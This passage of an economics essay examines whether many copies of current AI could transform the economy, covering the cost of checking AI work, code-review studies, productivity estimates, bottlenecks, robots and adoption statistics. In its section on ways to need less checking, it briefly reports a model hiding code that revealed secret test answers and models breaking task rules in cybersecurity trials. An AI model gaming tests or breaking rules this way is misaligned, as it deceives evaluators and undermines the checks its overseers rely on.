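Worldwide, the supply of chips still limits AI work more than the time people have to check it. The world's chips in late 2025 could have done the work of very roughly 100 million people. If each hour's worth of that work took a person 22 minutes to check and repair, checking and repairing all of it would take about 37 million people, or 4% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers. Checking would become a tighter limit as chips became more plentiful. If all one billion knowledge workers did nothing but supervise AI, they would match the output of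 2.7 billion people working without it. That would be a huge gain, but an economy growing by 30% a year would grow by as much in less than four years.

Individual professions could reach the limit much sooner, because supervisors aren't interchangeable. Someone checking a tax return has to know tax law, which takes years to learn.

### What happened to code review

Software firms were the first to run into this problem on a large scale. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different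 times, so the study could compare the change in each one's output with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

By April 2026, the average active developer at the company was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. In their preferred estimate, He and colleagues associate AI with a smaller increase, to 1.46 times, because their model removes the effects of company-wide changes. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on how much developers could use it. The extra work doesn't seem to have been padding, since the typical pull request got larger.

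The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

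This resembles the supervisor's problem, except that no queue built up, because the company shipped work with less human checking when people ran out of time. So far this doesn't appear to have done harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught as much as people had, or much of the earlier human review may have caught little. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss outages, some defects, and code that will be hard to maintain, and such problems can take years to appear.

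*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found the same pressure among other developers, whose extra review load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. These developers also said that AI reviewers helped them understand changes and decide where to look first.

More code doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software either. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared AI users with similar developers after the users adopted each generation of tools. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively with a programmer brought the total rise to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.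 MIT Sloan reports that the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so extra AI does little to make up for a shortage of people. Review is only one of the human steps between writing code and releasing it, so we can't tell from the study how much of the loss comes from checking. People also have to decide what to build, and some of the extra code may never have been meant for release. App stores received moderately more new apps, but total app use did not rise, and faster checking would not have raised it.

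Some evidence from AI developers points the other way. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, says that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16. Each day, agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher. Even a researcher who supervised them for a full eight hours could spend only about 10 minutes on each hour of running time. People can clearly keep many agents busy, but the running time includes time spent on tasks that failed.

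The Indian Express reported that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. But staff with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and a shortage of chips, rather than reviewers, may have delayed experiments. Still, if the productivity gain was even half what staff reported, much of their extra work did not speed up progress.

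### When checking costs more than the work

Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the cost of checking as the main limit on safe use of AI. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result rises when feedback takes longer to arrive and when experts who can judge it become scarcer. For some tasks, checking is then possible but costs more than it is worth. They think chatbots and image generators succeeded early because their output is easy to check, since users can see at a glance whether they like a picture.

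Their most useful prediction is that firms will still use AI when checking its work takes a lot of human time, but will be under pressure to leave the work unchecked, and hidden risks will build up. The company that He and colleagues studied fits the first part of this prediction, since human review declined while output kept growing. It is unknown whether hidden risks built up there. The claim that checking will take more human time is an assumption of the model, and it doesn't hold everywhere. In the port of Bun, an existing set of tests made it possible to check over a million lines of new code with little human time.

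The supervisor's multiplier is therefore a limit on how much work people can check properly. A firm can exceed that limit by checking less, but whether it should depends on the work.

### Ways to need less checking

Automatic tests help most where somebody can state in advance what a correct result looks like, as in moving a program to a new language, proving a theorem in Lean, or reconciling accounts with a bank statement. Suppose tests catch three-quarters of the failures in the supervisor's example and the AI tries again until its work passes. If new attempts are as good as the first ones, only about 6% of the work that reaches her is wrong, and her multiplier rises from 2.7 to 4.4. METR's repeated runs suggest these figures are optimistic, because a model that fails a task once often fails it again.

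Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to test for. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary, says that software maintainers rejected half of a set of AI-written changes that had passed the tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions. Models also sometimes cheat. In June 2026, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its submissions that revealed a task's secret tests, and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. Models may also reach a correct result by a forbidden method. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials in GDPx.

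AI checkers can read everything, which people can't, so they are good at deciding what a person should look at. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 insurance letters contain mistakes, and that a checker flags 40 of those along with 95 letters that are fine. A person then reads 135 letters instead of 1,000, and 10 letters with mistakes get through. The time saved would justify missing those mistakes in routine letters, but not in prescriptions. The checker should be a different model where possible, because copies of one model tend to share mistakes. It will be better at catching slips than misunderstandings.

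Checking a random sample works for large batches of similar jobs in which no single mistake matters much. If an AI sorts 10,000 invoices and a bookkeeper finds no errors in 300 chosen at random, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At two minutes per invoice, checking the sample takes her 10 hours, while checking every invoice would take 333. The batch could still contain nearly 100 wrong invoices. Because sampling can miss errors, it is no use for bridge designs, where one error can kill people. The firm also has to keep sampling, since a new supplier or a change to the AI's instructions can introduce new mistakes.

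Insurance suits errors that are rare, have a known cost, and can be fully compensated with money. Suppose one AI-drafted contract in 1,000 contains a mistake that costs $20,000, for an expected loss of $20 per contract. A lawyer who charges $100 to check each contract and catches nine mistakes out of ten prevents only $18 of that loss, so the firm would do better to pay an insurer $25. If one contract in 100 had such a mistake, the check would prevent $180 of losses and be worth paying for. However, insurers need records of past losses to set these prices, and thousands of copies making the same mistake in the same week could produce more claims than an insurer can pay.

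Accepting the errors takes the least human time. This makes sense when the user notices them straight away or when they hardly matter, as with first drafts, product name ideas, rough translations of a holiday website, or prototypes that nobody will depend on. People already use AI heavily for this sort of work, but employers pay little for most of it, because a task is seldom worth much if mistakes in it don't matter.

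None of these methods suits legal strategy or choosing what to research. Mistakes there are expensive and may take months or years to show, and only an expert can judge the work. A lawyer who has to read the cases herself before she trusts an argument may spend 30 minutes checking an hour of AI work. At that rate, copies would raise her output by less than half.

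## Whether automating part of the work transforms the economy

Even if people could check everything AI produced, automating part of the work might not transform the economy. Current models can do perhaps 5% to 20% of American work on their own, and the country's output would still depend on the rest. The simplest way to estimate the benefit is to multiply two numbers:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy affected × cost saved

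Suppose a country spends 10% of its income on legal and accounting work, and AI cuts the cost of that work by 30%. The country can then produce what it did before for 3% less (10% × 30%) and use the savings for something else. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) credits this method to the economist Daron Acemoglu.

### From exposed tasks to 0.7%

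In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years. His calculation has four steps:

1. About 20% of American work is exposed to AI.
2. Firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. The 23% comes from the study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues.
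3. AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of these tasks. Labour makes up a little over half of their total cost, so the overall saving is about 15%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7%.

Cunningham's (2025) table of growth forecasts lists Acemoglu's estimate as 0.07% a year. Acemoglu has not raised it as models have improved. Lichtenberg (June 2026) reported the estimate as a productivity gain of roughly 0.55% over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks. Output would rise more, by 1% to 1.5%, because firms would also invest in more equipment.

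The second and third steps are the weakest. The 23% is probably too low for language models, and the 27% comes from early studies of people using AI as an assistant. With higher inputs, the same rule gives a much larger answer. The human ratings in the 2023 exposure study imply that AI with additional software could save about 24% of working time. Since workers receive around two-thirds of national income, that saving would be worth about 16% of the economy. But this estimate leaves out the cost of the software and of checking the results, and it assumes that every firm uses AI for every exposed task.

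Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, replied to Acemoglu with two estimates. For one, they used his formula but interpreted the same kinds of evidence differently. For the other, they assumed that AI would raise productivity about as much as past technological revolutions did. Other economists have since produced estimates in the same range. The Japanese blog post *奇跡か伝説か?* (himaginary, 2025) quotes one by three OECD economists, and *AI Economics* (2026) describes another from Anthropic, based on how people use Claude.

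| Estimate | Percentage points added to yearly productivity growth | Total gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| OECD economists | 0.3–0.9 | 3–9% |
| Aghion and Bunel, Acemoglu's formula | 0.7 | 7% |
| Aghion and Bunel, past revolutions | 0.8–1.3 | 8–14% |
| Anthropic | 0.7–1.8 | 7–20% |

The same formula can give answers that differ by a factor of ten because differences in the inputs multiply. Doubling the exposed share, the profitable share and the saving makes the result eight times as large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) still described the published estimates as spanning orders of magnitude.

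Even the highest estimate in the table is less than two percentage points a year, far below the 30% growth that Davidson calls explosive. However, a formula based on cost savings leaves out new products and faster research. It is also accurate only for small changes, while the argument that many copies of today's AI could transform the economy depends on large changes.

### What happens when half the work is free

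The effect of a large change depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If the elasticity is zero, production needs the two kinds in fixed proportions, so unlimited accounting doesn't help without more of everything else. If it is one or higher, an unlimited supply of one kind makes total output unlimited.

Suppose the economy consists of two equally important kinds of work. AI can do the desk work but not the hands-on work. Let A be the amount of desk work and B the amount of hands-on work, and set both to 1 at the start. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output is

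Y = 1 / (½ × 1/A + ½ × 1/B)

Output Y equals 1 at first. If AI makes desk work free and unlimited, 1/A falls to zero and the formula becomes Y = 2B. B is still 1, so output doubles. Average speed follows the same formula, so covering the first half of a journey's distance instantly would only double your average speed.

The calculation so far assumes that the people who used to do desk work now produce nothing. Suppose instead that they all move to hands-on work and do it as well as the people already there. If they were half the workforce, B rises from 1 to 2, and output rises to 4. Making half of all tasks free therefore doubles output if the displaced workers stay idle and quadruples it if they all move. The quadrupling is optimistic, because accountants can't quickly become electricians, and twice as many electricians would need twice as many vans and tools.

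More generally, suppose AI makes a share s of the work free and the elasticity, σ, is below one. If the displaced workers stay idle, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

and if they all move to the remaining work, it is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

Both formulas follow from equations in a growth model by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*.

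### A higher level or faster growth

The quadrupling can happen only once. If it takes 20 years, it adds 7.2% a year to growth, and if it takes 50, it adds 2.8%. After that, the economy stays four times as large as it would have been, but the extra growth stops. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which permanently raised output per hour but raised its growth rate only while people were adopting the bulb.

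A one-time gain can still be very large. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of an article by Charles Jones, notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. At that rate, income takes 70 years to quadruple. Quadrupling it in 20 years would probably meet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle grade of transformation. But electricity, engines and computers have all arrived since 1870 without changing the long-run growth rate. Some of the gains from AI might likewise replace those from older technologies as those gains run out.

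The table shows how the gain depends on how much of the work becomes free, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. The last column also assumes that displaced workers move and that the change takes 20 years.

| Share of work made free | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move | Growth added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.1% |
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.9% |
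| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 7.2% |
| 75% | 4 times | 16 times | 14.9% |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 25.9% |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times | 34.9% |

AI would have to make about 93% of the work free to produce growth of 30% a year for 20 years. If AI made only half of the work free within five years, growth would average about 32% a year over that period and then fall back.

At the top of the estimated range, today's models could do 20% of American work on their own, worth about 13% of the economy. If all of that work became free, output would rise by 15% if the displaced workers stayed idle and by 33% if they moved to other work. Even if this took only ten years, it would add between 1.4% and 2.9% to output a year, which would be remarkable for a rich country but far short of explosive growth.

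People might also take some of the gain as free time. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety* cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath's point that higher productivity may not speed up growth if households choose to work less. If productivity quadrupled and everyone worked half as many hours, output would only double, although most people would probably be pleased with their lives.

### How tight the bottlenecks are

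These results depend heavily on the elasticity. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.5, making half the work free would raise output by 35% if displaced workers stayed idle and by about 170% if they moved. At 0.75, output would rise eightfold in the first case and sixteenfold in the second.

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. They rely on studies of how easily firms can replace workers with equipment, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits because firms in the studies could also automate new tasks, which makes workers look easier to replace. They also point out that computer chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown as computing got cheaper.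 The software study by Demirer and colleagues estimates an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which also suggests tight bottlenecks.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that, if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, free and unlimited cognitive labour would raise output by only 18%. They value that labour at a third of the economy. Conversable Economist quotes a similar result from Jones's article, in which AI replaces cognitive labour worth half of the economy's inputs and output rises by 19%. The formula gives the same figure with an elasticity of 0.2.

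But these figures hold the amount of other work fixed, which assumes that displaced office workers don't take other jobs. If they could all do the remaining work equally well, the 18% would become about 78%. The actual figure is probably between the two, depending on how many could retrain and whether they had enough equipment.

The elasticity could also be a poor guide to very large changes. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, all of which people have always done in some form, and treat inventions as new ways of doing them. If thinking became almost free, people might spend their money on things that hardly exist now, such as a private tutor for every child, and fewer of those things might need scarce human work. Nobody can measure how large this effect would be, because half the work in an economy has never become free.

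Bottlenecks also exist within jobs. The economist Michael Kremer described production in which one weak part can ruin the whole, as a rubber seal called an O-ring did on the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and a mistake in any one makes the result worthless. If AI does nine of them perfectly and a person gets the tenth right 80% of the time, the result is good only 80% of the time. But the person can now spend all day on the tenth task, and doing it better is much more valuable than before.

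Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses this idea to explain why radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them. Radiologists do more than read scans. If reading took up 75% of a radiologist's time and AI did it for free, she could handle four times as many patients, and hospitals might want more radiologists. Adding up exposed tasks can therefore exaggerate how many workers AI will replace. Jones does expect wages to fall in jobs where AI can do every task, such as driving for Uber.

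### When growth explodes

Some growth models predict growth of 30% a year or more, based on a feedback loop. Today, a richer country can buy more machines but not more people. If machines could do every task, including research and building more machines, extra output would pay for more machines, which would produce still more output. But if some essential task still needed people, the supply of people would limit growth.

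Jones and Tonetti trace this result to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), in which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that bottlenecks could hold growth back, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti list Epoch AI's GATE, a 2025 model of AI automation, among later works that find explosive growth possible when AI automates both.

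According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, research on explosive growth typically covers the case where AI can do 100% of tasks. Davidson's report gave growth above 30% a probability of about one-third on that assumption, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* put it at about one-half. Both forecasts are about AI much more capable than today's. Inference Magazine's own model, which covers the automation of cognitive work, adds only 3% to 9% a year to growth, and the magazine expects the lower end because of bottlenecks. Even that forecast assumes that models keep getting better at long tasks.

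Jones and Tonetti simulate the spread of automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite in the model before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Jones concludes that growth can speed up only when machines do the vast majority of the tasks that now hold it back.

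The forecasts are sensitive to details. By May 2026, Jones had rerun the faster simulation and got 13% for 2040. In the slower one, whether people eventually do 3% of tasks or none makes almost no difference for 75 years, but growth later explodes in one case and nearly stops in the other. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to disagreements about such bottlenecks.

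Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023 if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks. Cheaper copies of a frozen model would likewise make AI better value at the tasks it can do, without adding new ones. Firms could still spend years automating tasks that today's models can already do, so the effect of a freeze would not appear straight away.

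The 87% is uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

### Whether skill in maths and coding spreads

The economist Robin Hanson gives another reason for doubt on his blog Overcoming Bias. AI has improved fastest in maths and coding, where software can check the answers. Hanson compares this to a country that trains its people mainly in maths and tries to sell maths consulting to the world. The country wouldn't get rich, because the world doesn't want that much maths. Even if AI rapidly became superhuman in maths and coding, he would expect it to take decades to spread through much of the economy.

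Hanson's argument depends on what makes people intelligent. If smart people know a few general tricks for learning, an AI that masters maths might quickly learn plumbing or management too. He bets that smart people mostly have better brain hardware for applying many particular skills, so developers would have to teach AI each kind of work separately. That would also make copies less valuable, because a million copies of a brilliant mathematician would still not know how to run a hospital. But today's models do well on many self-contained office tasks as well as maths, so his comparison fits their newest gains better than the models as a whole.

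He also points out that total pay for programmers (their number times their wages) has not noticeably risen, which he thinks it would have if AI had made them much more productive. A reader replied that it is too early to tell, because companies have not yet been through a full year of pay reviews and hiring plans since AI agents became clearly useful. Flat total pay is also consistent with large productivity gains, because total pay rises only if customers want enough extra software to make up for the smaller amount of labour in each program. Farming became far more productive, yet according to Inference Magazine it shrank from 90% of the economy to 0.8%.

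### Robots and physical work

Physical work is the hardest bottleneck for copies of language models, which can plan a building but not lay its bricks. Jones and Tonetti list several jobs that people seem likely to keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Progress on physical skills has often been slow. Driving is only one such skill, and Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency.

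Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes nearly all of its author's disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to different expectations about robots. He expects robots to match a typical human at general physical work around 2030, whereas the slower Jones and Tonetti forecast implies they will do so in the 2040s or later. If he is right, shortages of things like energy would replace human labour as the main limit on growth, which he expects to reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

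He thinks robot software can already learn about as well as people do, and that the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering and the cost of training. As evidence that software can make up for clumsy hardware, he cites two projects in which robots learned dexterous movements. These projects make capable robots more plausible, but they don't show that a robot could rewire an old house as reliably and cheaply as an electrician.

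A forecast of what would happen if AI stopped getting more intelligent at its 2027 level also depends mainly on robots. In this forecast, growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year because engineers would keep fitting the existing AI into robots, which would replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030. Critics doubt both predictions, and don't expect robots to replace that much manual labour by 2030 even if AI keeps improving.

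Even if the prediction about manual labour came true, it wouldn't be enough to establish the one about growth. Suppose manual workers earn half of all wages, or about a third of the economy's income, and robots do their work at half the cost. Replacing 10% of manual labour would then save

10% × 1/3 × 50% = 1.7%

of the economy's costs. Over three years, that adds less than 0.6 percentage points a year to growth. Raising world growth from 3% to 5% in this way would require robots to take over another 12% of today's manual labour every year. The effect would be larger if factories built many more robots than there were workers to replace, because the robots would then add to the total workforce. That would take enormous investment in factories, materials and power, and it would work only if robots could do most of the jobs involved.

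This growth would also depend on further training. Supporters of the forecast accept that making robots affordable requires mass-producing a few designs, and that the robots would need substantial training for particular kinds of work. With fixed weights, that training couldn't happen, so the robots would have only the skills existing models could give them. Under fixed training scale, developers could train new robot models, but they would still need data on physical movement, which is much scarcer than text. They can generate some of it in simulations, but these use a lot of computing power, so if a chip shortage had halted larger training runs, it would slow robot development too.

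## How fast existing AI capability spreads

If training runs stopped growing tomorrow, firms would still need years to adopt the models that already exist. Whether many copies of today's AI could transform the economy depends heavily on how many years that takes. A gain that adds a third to a country's output would add about 2.9% a year if it took ten years, but only about 0.6% a year if it took fifty.

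"Adoption" can mean several things, as the injury-claims firm shows. AI is available to the firm once it can buy a subscription. First use comes when the paralegal pastes one medical record into a chatbot. Use is deep when everyone at the firm gives AI all the routine records every week. Reorganisation means changing how the firm works. For example, clients might upload their own records, AI might summarise them overnight, and the firm might start taking small claims that used to cost more to handle than they earned. Most of the economic gain probably comes from deep use and reorganisation, but the most quoted statistics measure first use.

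Copying a model's weights makes it available almost at once. A factory that wanted electricity in 1900 might have had to wait for a power line, whereas a law firm can start using a new model within minutes. But copying the weights doesn't help the firm reorganise around the model.

### Why electricity and tractors took decades

American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s. Electricity overtook steam in manufacturing only around 1920, and the switch was not complete until the 1940s, according to Rinehart's testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026).

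The best-known explanation comes from the economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Many owners simply replaced the engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors and arranged the building around the order of the work. Narayanan said in the July keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, that this took about 40 years and also changed how firms trained, hired and fired people. Owners also had reason to hesitate, because much of what they knew about running a steam-powered factory would be useless in the new kind.

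Tractors spread slowly for a different reason. Farmers in the Wheat Belt of Kansas and the Dakotas adopted them in the 1920s, but tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt. Rinehart quotes the economist Daniel Gross, who found that early tractors suited only a narrow range of jobs and spread widely once manufacturers had made them able to do more kinds of work. The early machines couldn't do much of the work on corn farms, so habit alone doesn't explain the delay.

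If models stop improving, the gains from AI could still continue for decades as businesses reorganise to use it, as they did with electricity. But if AI's spread depends on improvements to the technology itself, as the tractor's did, adoption will stall at tasks the models can't do, unless better software or fine-tuning can extend their abilities.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies spread faster. This average is a poor forecast for AI because it includes the time a technology took to first reach a country, and chatbots arrived almost everywhere within months.

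### Why measured output may fall first

Reorganising takes complementary investment, such as redesigning processes, cleaning data and training staff. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued that this investment distorts productivity statistics, because firms pay for it now but official figures include little of what they get in return.

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who each handle 1,000 claims a year. One year, ten of them stop handling claims and redesign the process around AI. The firm handles 90,000 claims instead of 100,000 with the same number of people, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The statistics don't count the new process as output, even though it will last. The next year, all 100 employees go back to handling claims and manage 1,200 each. Measured productivity rises by a third, although the firm is only 20% better at handling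 claims than when it started. On a graph, the fall and the larger rise that follows form a J shape.

Flat productivity figures are therefore hard to interpret, since they could mean either that AI is useless or that firms are investing heavily in it. The J-curve is a good explanation for disappointing figures only if firms are reorganising.

Some evidence suggests that firms gain more from AI when they also invest in software and training. Rinehart describes a study of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. The effect was about 2.4% larger for each extra percentage point of spending on software, and 5.9% larger for each extra point on training. Small firms saw no clear gain. Firms that spend more on training may also be better run in other ways, so some of the difference may not come from the training itself.

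### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reproduces the results.

Small changes in a survey question can affect measured AI use more than months of real growth. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used in "producing goods or services". A chart in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees answered yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% answered yes to the new one by February 2026.

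In October 2026, the bureau changed the wording again, because an executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes fell to 24.2%. The yes share was 25.0% in the next survey. The new name may have confused some firms that use AI, though nobody has established this.

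Other measures give much higher figures. The payments company Ramp counts how many of its business customers pay for an AI product (St. Louis Fed, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026), and Inc. Russia reports Ramp's figures for October. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for its August 2026 report, and Benaich explains what McKinsey's headline figure covers in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026).

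| Source | What counts as use | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | A US firm used AI in any function in the last two weeks | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Ramp, from Inc. Russia | A Ramp customer paid for AI that month | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | An executive says the firm currently uses AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey, from Benaich | A respondent says their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

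Ramp's customers are more likely than most firms to use digital financial tools, and more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The gap between the Census figure and the executives' figure is more surprising. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the executives' figure for the United States alone at 78%, when the Census figure was about 18%.

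Firm size explains part of the gap. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, the 18% of firms that used AI employed 32% of the workforce, which is still far below 78%. Federal Reserve staff have given other reasons, according to TechInformed, including how surveys phrase the question, how much the respondent knows, and the wish to give an answer that sounds good.

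Individuals have taken up AI faster than most firms. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026) says about one in six people with internet access used ChatGPT every week in September 2026. If six billion people are online, that is about a billion users. But only 30% of the messages from individual accounts were about work.

### How much they use it

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of American workers which of their tasks they use AI for. At least one worker in five uses it in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks. At least half of workers use it in 40% of occupations, but for fewer than 3% of tasks, according to a St. Louis Fed column on the same research.

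Nearly four in ten employed adults used generative AI for work in a given week in the spring of 2026, according to Dror Poleg's summary of survey data. AI assisted with a much smaller share of American work hours, 5.7% in August 2025 (a St. Louis Fed figure cited by The National). *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) reports that the share of work hours saved by AI rose from 1.6% in early 2025 to 2.2% in early 2026. Current models could probably do 5% to 20% of American work on their own, so employers are getting much less from them than they could.

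The savings are workers' own estimates, which may be too high. Rinehart describes a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers thought AI had cut their working time by 20%, when it had made them 19% slower. The trial was small and used tools from early 2025, but it shows that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

Spending is even more uneven than use. Among the 85,000 companies that Ramp tracks, the median company spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, while the median for the top 1% was $10,200. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of its customers provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from all of them. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, the median company's $16.32 buys about 400,000 output tokens, about half the minimum that GPT-5 needed to match one day of software work. A firm could get far more from a cheaper model or a flat-rate subscription,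 but the typical company is not yet using anything like a workforce of copies.

The gap between the heaviest users and the typical firm is also widening. OpenAI reports that in June 2026, firms in the top tenth by AI use generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as the median firm, up from 2.6 times in January. More tokens don't necessarily mean more finished work, but the gap suggests that most customers are no longer limited by access to a model.

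Firms have hardly begun to reorganise around AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of small firms whose owners had attended the bank's business programme, in which 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Large companies are further along. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Of all respondents, 37% reported a positive effect on profits.

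In the Census Bureau's working paper, 66% of the firms using AI relied on it only to help people with their tasks, and 2% had reduced employment because of it. About nine in ten of the executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. A newer version of the study covers seven countries and puts the gain in productivity growth at only 0.2% a year, according to *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа. These findings support the J-curve only weakly, since firms that had reorganised extensively would more often have reported a dip in productivity.

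An experiment at Slovakia's central bank suggests that organizations could gain more from AI by reassigning work. Rinehart says that workers in routine roles got some of the largest individual gains from AI, but that AI was more useful for non-routine tasks. A simulation suggested that moving people between tasks to suit these strengths, which no employee could have done alone, could raise total output by more than 7%.

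### A curve to 80%

Many technologies have spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slowly again at the end. On such a curve, the odds of use (the share of firms that use the technology divided by the share that don't) grow by a constant factor, g, each year. If u₀ is the share at the start, the share u after t years satisfies

u / (1 − u) = u₀ / (1 − u₀) × g^t

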